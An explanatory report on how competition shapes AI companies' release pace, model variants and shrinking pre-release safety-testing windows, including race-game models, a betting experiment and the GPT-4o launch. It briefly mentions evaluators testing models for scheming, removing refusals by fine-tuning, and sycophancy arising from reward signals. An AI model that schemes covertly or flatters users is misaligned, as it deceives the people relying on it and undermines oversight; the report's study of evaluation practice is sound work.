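# How competition shapes which AI models companies launch, how fast, and how well they are tested

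## How AI companies make, name and time their releases

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies build large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to write, answer questions, produce computer code and carry out long tasks on a computer. They sell the models by subscription or charge software developers for each use. The best models are close in quality, so customers can switch between them, and every company has reason to launch something new before its customers leave. A launch may bring an entirely new model, a cheaper version of an old one, a version adapted for one profession, or a feature inside a chatbot. Before a launch, staff and sometimes outsiders test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Testing takes time, and people in and around the industry disagree about how much competition reduces it.

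### One base model, many products

The first stage, pre-training, is the expensive one. A company adjusts a model until it is good at predicting what comes next in a vast body of text. Leading models have trained for more than 100 days on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a lot of knowledge but makes a poor assistant.

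Post-training turns the base model into a product people will pay for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. Staff first train the base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. Changing how these signals are weighted can make the same base model behave noticeably differently. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major post-training updates to the model in ChatGPT, its chatbot, without changing the model's name.

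A variant is a version that a company makes from an existing model, by training it further, shrinking it or changing its settings, and releases under a separate name or label. Size is the most common label. According to *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 44 model versions from six families, Anthropic sells its Claude models as Haiku (small and fast), Sonnet (medium) and Opus (large), while Google sells its Gemini models as Flash and Pro. A company can make a small model by distillation, which means training it on the output of a large one. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether two sizes share a base model.

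Some variants need no new training. A company can sell versions of a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, that use different amounts of computation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes the "pro" version as the ordinary reasoning model with a setting that spends more computation on each answer. Other options are product features rather than model variants. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with four optional personalities, including Cynic and Nerd, all running on the same model.

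Most of these products are general-purpose, meaning companies train and sell them for many kinds of task. A specialised model is a model, or a product built on one, that a company tunes and sells for a single field such as coding or health. Customers can now make their own specialised models. For example, Amazon's Nova Forge service lets a business blend its data into Amazon's models at several points in training (S&P Global, *Generative AI Digest*, 2026).

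### Why a variant is cheaper and quicker

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, illustrates the difference with rough numbers in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In its example, pre-training GPT-4.5 cost $200 million and post-training it cost $2 million. From about September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made post-training far more productive, so the same $2 million spent on a base model that cost only $20 million could match the older result. A company that already owns the base model has paid the larger sum, so its next variant needs only further post-training.

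These figures exclude the cost of experiments. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only around 10% of it on the final training of released models. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to trial runs, artificial training data and models that were never released. Large-scale post-training also requires many trial runs, so a variant is cheap mainly compared with a new base model.

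The saving in time may matter more. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less computing power to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI chose to post-train a smaller model because post-training one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long. It points to pressure from rivals, with Anthropic ahead in coding, and to the public's expectation since late 2023 of a model called GPT-5. Epoch AI is inferring this from outside the company, and concedes that OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run. If the inference is right, competition influenced the model's size as well as its release date.

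### From finished training to launch

OpenAI set out its own review process in May 2025. A finished candidate goes through roughly these steps:

1. Staff run offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding, conversation and general usefulness.
2. Experienced staff spend time talking to the model. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".
3. Safety evaluations test mainly whether a malicious user could get harmful help, and how the model answers on subjects such as suicide. If the model may be at the frontier of ability, staff also check whether it could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teams (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) go to work on it.
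4. In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares their ratings and habits.
5. The company launches the model. For "big new launches" it also publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Google calls its equivalent a model card.

Pre-release testing, the search for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, happens mostly in step 3. Much of the rest of the process measures whether people will like the product. Even in step 3, OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress than to stop a launch. It promised to change this after it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

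External evaluators, outside bodies given access to a model to test it, also do their work at this stage. The best known are METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports 5,000 hours of red-teaming, with partners that included the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Some companies also run a limited preview, in which they release the model to chosen users before, or instead of, releasing it to everyone.

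A company's safety framework governs part of this process. It sets out in writing which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. Under its own framework, OpenAI treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and switched on extra safeguards, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. Frameworks also set when tests are due. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's rules, which require a first assessment for any model that staff are optimising for frontier abilities or that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to pre-train. They also require repeat assessments every six months, because post-training can add abilities to a model that has already passed.

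The safety checks a release gets therefore depend heavily on what the company itself counts as "frontier" or "big". Under the process OpenAI described, a variant that staff regarded as a modest update could be released with no system card and no test for weapons risk. Testing also comes late, so if training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, testers have less time. This was the complaint after GPT-4o's release in 2024.

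### What a company gains by launching

New AI models attract news coverage. The day before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted at the model's code name by posting a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, covered the launch for Fortune the next day and included test scores that OpenAI had supplied. Coverage like this carries scores to customers who never look at a leaderboard. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes this channel in its map of how evaluation results travel, but the map was drawn to build a simulation and doesn't measure how strong each channel is.

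Companies benefit from a high leaderboard rank because buyers find it hard to judge models themselves. Dave and colleagues say that customers and investors both use scores as a stand-in for quality, so money goes to whoever scores highest. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the top four companies on Arena, where people vote between the answers of competing models, were within 22 points of each other: Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. If these ratings work like chess ratings, a 22-point gap means that voters prefer the first-place model's answer to the fourth-place model's about 53 times in 100. A modest round of post-training could reverse the order.

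Customers do switch AI companies, partly because of price. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to a count by the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential". Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that frontier abilities become widely available in less than a year. Companies can respond with a better flagship model or a cheaper variant, and many do both.

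A rival's launch can also affect when a company announces a model. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and S&P Global says the release set off a run of announcements, first of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and then of GPT-5.2. The sequence alone is weak evidence that these models were built in response, since models take months to build, but companies have much more freedom to choose the week they announce them.

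Investors, too, want steady improvements. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that both face pressure to justify those prices with better and better models. Anthropic filed its listing document in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads it as a warning to investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI speeds up its own development, and he calls this speedup the core business plan. Listing documents tend to spell out every risk, so the warning is weaker evidence than the plan itself.

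### How often they release

Across the field, the best-documented count of new AI models is falling. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's database, found 119 notable models in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. OpenAI released 19 of the 2025 models, Google 12, the Chinese company Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7, xAI 5 and Meta 3. Epoch AI's staff choose models for technical advances, historical importance or heavy citation. They keep adding older models, so the 2025 figure may rise.

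Counts of only the leading companies suggest the opposite. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted flagship text and reasoning models from seven companies and found that the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which software compiled automatically from another tracker, covers more companies and many more versions.

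| Count | What it includes | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Notable AI models worldwide | 119 | 98 | 95 | – |
| Segreto | Flagship models, seven companies | 8 | 12 | 24 | 23 (first half) |
| Keenable | Public frontier language models, ten companies | 21 | 55 | 84 | 55 (to July) |

Both trackers recorded far more releases from the leading companies in 2025 than in 2023, but they differ on 2026. Segreto's figures imply that the pace nearly doubled again, while Keenable's imply a rise of about 12% if the rest of the year follows the first seven months. Neither is a strong source, and the difference comes largely from what each one counts as a release.

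To avoid relying on model names, Dave and colleagues measured how long each company takes to beat its own best score on a test. Using Epoch AI's data on 20 benchmarks, they found a median gap of 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic, 3.0 for xAI, 3.6 for Google and 4.8 for Meta, whose figure rests on only nine of the benchmarks. OpenAI's mean gap is 4.4 months, much higher than its median, so its progress comes in bursts with some long waits between them. Because the figures pool several years, they cannot show whether any company is accelerating. The timing rules in a safety framework matter because, at a pace of under three months, a company that relied only on a six-monthly check would usually beat its own record twice between checks.

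SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) found that only Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up their releases. It counted six major releases from Anthropic in the year to June 2026, roughly triple its earlier rate, and five from OpenAI, more than double its earlier rate. Google had held steady until a burst that spring, the Chinese company DeepSeek kept an even pace, and Meta had no major releases. The counting rule is questionable because SwiftAlerts says it leaves out point releases, yet its examples of what qualifies include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The totals are so small that reclassifying two or three models could change the finding. SwiftAlerts also acknowledges that extra money, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same increase.

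### The pull towards a single model

Competing companies sometimes reduce the number of models they offer. By mid-2025 ChatGPT offered GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, names that meant nothing to most people. In August OpenAI replaced all five with GPT-5, which it presented as "one unified system". A router assesses each request and sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model. OpenAI said users no longer had to choose the "right" model for a task.

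The single name GPT-5 still covered several models. OpenAI's system card lists six, each with the older model it succeeded, and OpenAI says there that it plans to merge the fast and reasoning models later. The card deals mainly with two of the six and leaves evaluations of the others to an appendix. Some users also disliked the change and found GPT-5 colder and less helpful on simple tasks, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'*.

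OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 is stronger evidence against the idea that rivalry breeds specialised products. Gemini 3 had beaten ChatGPT on several benchmarks, and Google was winning users with its image generator, Nano Banana. On 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red", the highest level of urgency OpenAI uses internally, and calling for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to people familiar with the memo cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) lists personalisation, image generation, speed and reliability as the priorities. OpenAI delayed advertising, a personal assistant named Pulse, and specialised agents for health and shopping, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares 'Code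 Red'*. The memo's contents come from press reports, but Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, publicly confirmed the code red and described it as a way to decide what could wait. Under pressure from a rival, OpenAI moved people from narrower products to its general one. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had done less damage than he feared, and Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reported that he expected to lift the code red in January.

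GPT-5.2 followed ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. Simo denied that the code red had set the date, and said the model had been in the works for many months. Selected customers had been trying it for several weeks, so Kahn concludes that it was finished before the memo. Search Engine Land reported that Altman had also told staff in the memo to expect a new reasoning model the following week, so a date already existed. The memo therefore probably didn't lead OpenAI to build the model, but this evidence doesn't show whether Gemini 3, which came out about two weeks before the memo, hurried the launch. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo* mentions reports that some employees had asked for a delay. They reportedly wanted time to improve the model, which is different from asking for time to test its safety. Simo said that OpenAI releases models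 only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures.

Even GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, came in three versions, Instant, Thinking and Pro, and OpenAI promoted it above all for professional work. On OpenAI's own test of tasks from law, accounting and other occupations, it matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5 four months earlier. Stanford HAI observes that as overall ratings converge, companies compete more on cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. They were already competing in coding, where OpenAI hoped GPT-5.2 would win back programmers who had gone to Anthropic.

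## An experiment on racing: when people choose the unsafe option

Game theorists study hurried launches with simple models in which a developer can either take precautions and finish later or skip them and finish first. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built such a model in *To regulate or not* because they had little data on how AI developers behave. They wanted to know when competition pushes developers into risks that leave all of them worse off.

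### The race game

Two teams race to finish the same technology, which takes *W* rounds of work at normal speed. In each round, each team chooses the safe or the unsafe option.

- A safe team pays a cost *c* for its precautions and works at normal speed.
- An unsafe team pays nothing and works *s* times as fast, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds.
- Both teams earn a little each round by sharing a market worth *b*. The faster team gets more of it.
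- The first team to finish wins a prize *B*. Teams that finish together split it.
- A team that always plays unsafe has a chance *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. A team that skips precautions half the time runs half that risk.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than work out their best move. Some always play safe, some always play unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Copying higher earners can lead the whole population to adopt a strategy that leaves everyone with low earnings.

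Suppose the prize is so large that the other sums hardly matter, and compare what each team earns per round. Two safe teams split *B* after *W* rounds, so each averages *B*/2*W*. Two unsafe teams split it after only *W*/*s* rounds but keep it with probability 1 − *p*, so each averages (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W*. The safe pair does better when 1 is greater than (1 − *p*)*s*, which means:

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

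Whether safety spreads is another matter, because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. It averages (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W*, and the safe team gets nothing. In a population split evenly between the two types, each player meets both kinds of rival equally often. Safe play then earns more only if *B*/2*W* exceeds (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sB*/2*W*), which simplifies to:

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

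Between these two values, both teams would be better off playing safe, but imitation leads them to play unsafe. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the range is 1 − 1/1.5 to 1 − 1/4.5, or 33% to 78%, which matches the figures Han and colleagues give. The table uses their prize of 10,000 and their 100 rounds, and shows average earnings per round from the prize alone.

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Imitation leads to |
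|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 | Unsafe play, which pays both more |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 | Unsafe play, which pays both less |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | 0 | Unsafe play, which pays both less |
| 80% | 50 | 15 | 30 | 0 | Safe play |

At a 60% risk, a team earns more by playing unsafe whatever its rival does. At 70%, a team facing a safe rival earns more by staying safe (50 against 45), and unsafe play spreads only because a safe team gets nothing if it wrongly expects its rival to stay safe. The threshold between these two cases is a risk of 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 67%. Two teams that trusted each other could both stay safe above that threshold, but below it the payoffs would also have to change.

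More competitors make the problem worse. With five teams, the upper end of the range rises from 78% to 94%, because one reckless team can take the prize from all the careful ones. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more companies shifts those companies towards speed. Who competes with whom also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found much less unsafe play when a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few.

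### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a version of this game for money (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). They recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing a competitor for "technological supremacy". Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes plus a bonus of up to £5, and the prize for winning the race was worth £2.

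A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe play also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player further ahead at the end won. Only the winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds the player had played unsafe. For a player who chose unsafe every time, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

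These rules change the thresholds. Two players who always chose safe could expect 59 points each, and two who always chose unsafe could expect 68 points each multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Always choosing safe therefore gave a pair the higher expected score when the maximum risk was above about 13%, as it was in two of the three groups.

People chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. In the 90% group, two players who always chose the unsafe option could expect about 7 points each instead of 59. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose the unsafe option less often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's appetite for risky gambles would influence how often they chose it, but neither prediction held. The 10% group, which they added later, chose the unsafe option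 more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

The findings in the paper's title came from unplanned analyses. The strongest finding was that the odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had played unsafe in the previous round than if the rival had played safe. For a player who would otherwise choose unsafe 50% of the time, that means about 70%. But some pairs may have been reckless throughout, which would produce the same pattern. In another analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline, the odds for players who had just played safe were only about 1.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

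The evidence that falling behind leads people to choose the unsafe option is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. One unsafe round against a safe rival opens a gap of only half a step, so the effect would usually be smaller. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In a simpler analysis that combined all these situations, players who were ahead leaned slightly towards unsafe play.

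The experiment also can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition, because no one played without a rival. It does show that many people keep taking a risk that is bad for them on average when it brings speed and immediate pay. Their choices couldn't hurt anyone outside the pair, and a setback cost a few pounds, so these choices were very different from a company's decision to cut a week of testing.

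Language models can't substitute for executives here either. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven models play the same game. Models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the score, and presenting the game differently could change their choices.

### Launches have no finish line

An AI company that wins a launch has to defend its lead a few months later. Han and colleagues model a similar situation in a second version of their game, where the final prize is so distant that income from each round matters more. Whether a safe pair does better then no longer depends on speed. The chance of catching unsafe teams matters most, because a team that is caught earns nothing in that round. With a market worth 4 and precautions costing 1, a 50% chance of being caught in each round is enough for always-safe teams to beat always-unsafe ones, even with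 no risk of disaster. When the prize is huge, being caught barely matters because the team can still win the race.

Companies may be playing both games at once, since subscriptions and fees resemble the second version and investors' hopes of an enormous payoff from advanced AI resemble the first. Han and colleagues also conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in parts of the slow race, but that conclusion depends on a measure of social welfare that counts only the developers' earnings, not effects on the public.

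In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, argue that companies in a race without an end still have reason to hurry if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. The pressure is greatest when the gap between companies is small, as it was among the leaders on Arena in March 2026. A company far ahead has less reason to give up safety for speed. They concede that being first may not be worth much, because a later company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If so, the pressure to cut testing is weaker, and some companies did hold models back in 2026.

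Repeated launches also let companies reward each other's restraint, but only if they can see it. Players in the experiment saw their rival's choice after every round, whereas a company sees its rival's launch date and often has to guess how much testing came before it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that earn continuing profits while their research raises the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, provided the danger grows large enough relative to the profits. If they find out too slowly, racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by stopping alone.

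Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Firms in the model race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and safety research moves at half the speed of the fastest possible development. Both firms are then better off keeping pace with safety research once racing carries a risk equivalent to about 5% a year. Restraint is harder when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

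In both models a disaster ruins everyone, so each firm has a reason to care about the risks its rival takes. Most bad launches do narrower harm. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice hurts its users and perhaps its maker, and rivals may gain the customers who leave. A company's caution about ordinary product failures depends mainly on how much they would hurt the company itself.

### Why drug makers behave differently

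Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, yet they don't generally compete by abandoning safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, industry standards, lawsuits and customers make drug makers pay for much of the harm they cause, which makes it hard for competition to push safety below a certain level. They don't test this explanation, and they allow that other factors may contribute.

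The race game helps show what such a floor does. In the game, *p* is the chance that the developer loses its winnings. If other people bear the harm, *p* can stay low even when a product is very dangerous to the public. In the worked example, when *p* is below 33%, both developers earn more by playing unsafe and have no reason to want a common rule. Making them pay for more of the harm raises *p*. A modest rise may only move them into the range where each would prefer that both were safe but neither stays safe. They then have a reason to ask for regulation.

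A fine on top of the lost winnings works in a similar way. At a 60% risk of disaster and a prize of 10,000, a fine of just over 2,200 would make imitation favour safety. Above about 3,300, an unsafe team would expect to lose money even against an unsafe rival. These figures assume that every disaster leads to a fine. If only one in ten did, the first figure would rise to about 22,000, more than twice the prize. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can't lose more than it can pay, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

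They expected all these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers, regulators and the companies themselves can't easily judge how safe a model is. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, or spreads so widely that nobody can trace it to one company. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and companies can move to another country.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, mainly over the company's claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints also accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing. The courts have not yet tested these allegations.

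The European Union has had liability rules for defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the update into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it wasn't at fault, but not for money the agent loses. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the Parliament is split over whether to bring such rules back.

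Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI releases. A company that launches a model every three months would release a dozen during a three-year case. Courts typically act after someone has been hurt, whereas a drug maker usually needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new medicine.

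## GPT-4o's fixed launch date and the shrinking time for tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The company's leaders had chosen the date before staff tested the model for catastrophic risks. The launch was the first big chance to apply OpenAI's new safety framework. Most of what outsiders know about the weeks before the launch comes from a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal reprinted. Its reporters spoke to three anonymous sources familiar with the launch and to a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which runs the tests for catastrophic risk.

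### One week of testing

OpenAI invited employees to a launch party for GPT-4o before testing began. Testers then fitted the catastrophic-risk evaluations into one week, despite complaints from some employees. "We basically failed at the process," one source told The Washington Post. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

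The preparedness team's representative agreed that the tests took a week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. He had expected the problem, and in April he and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that as a fallback OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests found anything alarming. The team held dry runs and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results, to expect little time for analysis.

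Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, denied that it had cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She promised more time in future and pointed out that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* notes that this work delayed the voice feature, which many users had expected at launch, until the autumn.

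The fallback plan is the best evidence for OpenAI's side, because a bad test result would have changed which version the company released. The plan also protected the launch date, since OpenAI would still have had a version to launch on 13 May.

The squeezed week was only part of the testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of published access periods by the blogger miclchen, reports that outside red teams had access to successive snapshots of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch. They continued testing until late June, six weeks after the launch, perhaps because the voice feature had not yet been released.

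More time would probably not have changed the decision on catastrophic risk. OpenAI's staff expected the model to pass. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing their own goals), judged GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of scheming on a catastrophic scale. Its *A Science of Scheming* dates that finding to August 2024. The employees objected to the testing process, which would also have applied to a more dangerous model.

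### The allegation about Google

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. They allege that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death*, they allege he moved it to the day before Google launched a competing Gemini model. Lawyers in later cases have repeated the claim. A Tech Justice Law Project press release accuses OpenAI of compressing months of safety testing into a week to beat Gemini, and the group's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team.

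The Post's reporting supports part of this account. Its sources said that leaders set the launch date and that the tests took a week. But the article doesn't mention anyone moving the date, or Google as the reason, so the claim that Altman moved it to beat Google remains an allegation. The Carrier complaint also quotes one of the Post's anonymous sources, so the two accounts are not independent where they agree. The two companies launched a day apart, which suggests a connection. But the preparedness team already knew in April that time would be tight, so a last-minute change in May can't explain the whole shortage of testing time.

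Even if it is true, the missing weeks did not necessarily cause the deaths. OpenAI defined catastrophic risks as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. A longer round of tests for those risks would not have examined how the model behaves over months of conversation with one suicidal teenager. A later launch would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time for a different kind of test. The company also changed the model repeatedly over the following year, including with an update it withdrew in 2025, so later users were not talking to exactly the version staff had tested.

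### From months to days

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) appeared on 11 April 2025, less than a year after Held promised more time. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities surfaced only after two months. Some testers had only days with the new model, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies as o3. The Decoder reports that sources attribute the rush to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. A current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

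By July 2026, outside organisations were making the same complaint. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some evaluators said they were getting far less time to test models before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks.

The table compares these reports with the testing periods that evaluators and companies have published for particular models. miclchen compiled most of the published figures, using an AI model to gather them from original documents and then spot-checking the results.

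| Model | Launch | Who tested | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI's testers | 6 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | 1 week |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | Some testers, unnamed | Days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Under a week |
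| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Various | July 2026 | Some external evaluators | Days instead of weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

The big drop in testing time came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Published periods have varied since then. METR had six days with o1-preview, three weeks with o3 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its three weeks with o3 show that the "days" reported by the Financial Times did not apply to every tester. Still, the two shortest periods for any named model, three working days and three days, both date from 2026.

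The comparison with GPT-4 is rough because GPT-4's six months cover all of its testing, while most of the other figures cover a single team. Many evaluations have no published testing period. METR (2026) lists the kinds of access it had to GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no dates, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* mentions only "a limited period". The published periods may therefore be unusually long or short.

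The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4 is the only model in the table that met that standard. METR had three weeks with o3, or about 15 working days.

### What testers can't do in a few days

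*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests in which staff look for better ways to draw out a model's abilities also take one to two weeks. The deepest assessments, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes trials with human volunteers, can take several weeks. The institute designs its tests in advance so that it can start at once, and it has probably become faster since it wrote this. Even so, by its estimates, three working days leave time for little beyond automated tests.

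Short testing periods make it harder to establish the worst a model could do. A model that refuses to help with a dangerous task may still be capable of it. To find out, evaluators can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples until it stops refusing and does the task as well as it can. Assembling the examples, training the model and running the tests again is hard to do in a week. Evaluators also need the company's permission. The institute considers access to fine-tuning important for high-quality evaluations, but companies worry about what could leak. In 2026, OpenAI gave METR a partial substitute, a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards. Such a version shows what the model will do when it doesn't refuse, but not what it could do after extra training in, say, virology.

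Evaluators may also end up testing the wrong version. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, includes a diary of its two weeks in November 2025:

- On 4 November METR received an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through its development.
- On 7 November it received a newer one.
- On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the newer checkpoint as final.
- On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
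- On 14 November METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

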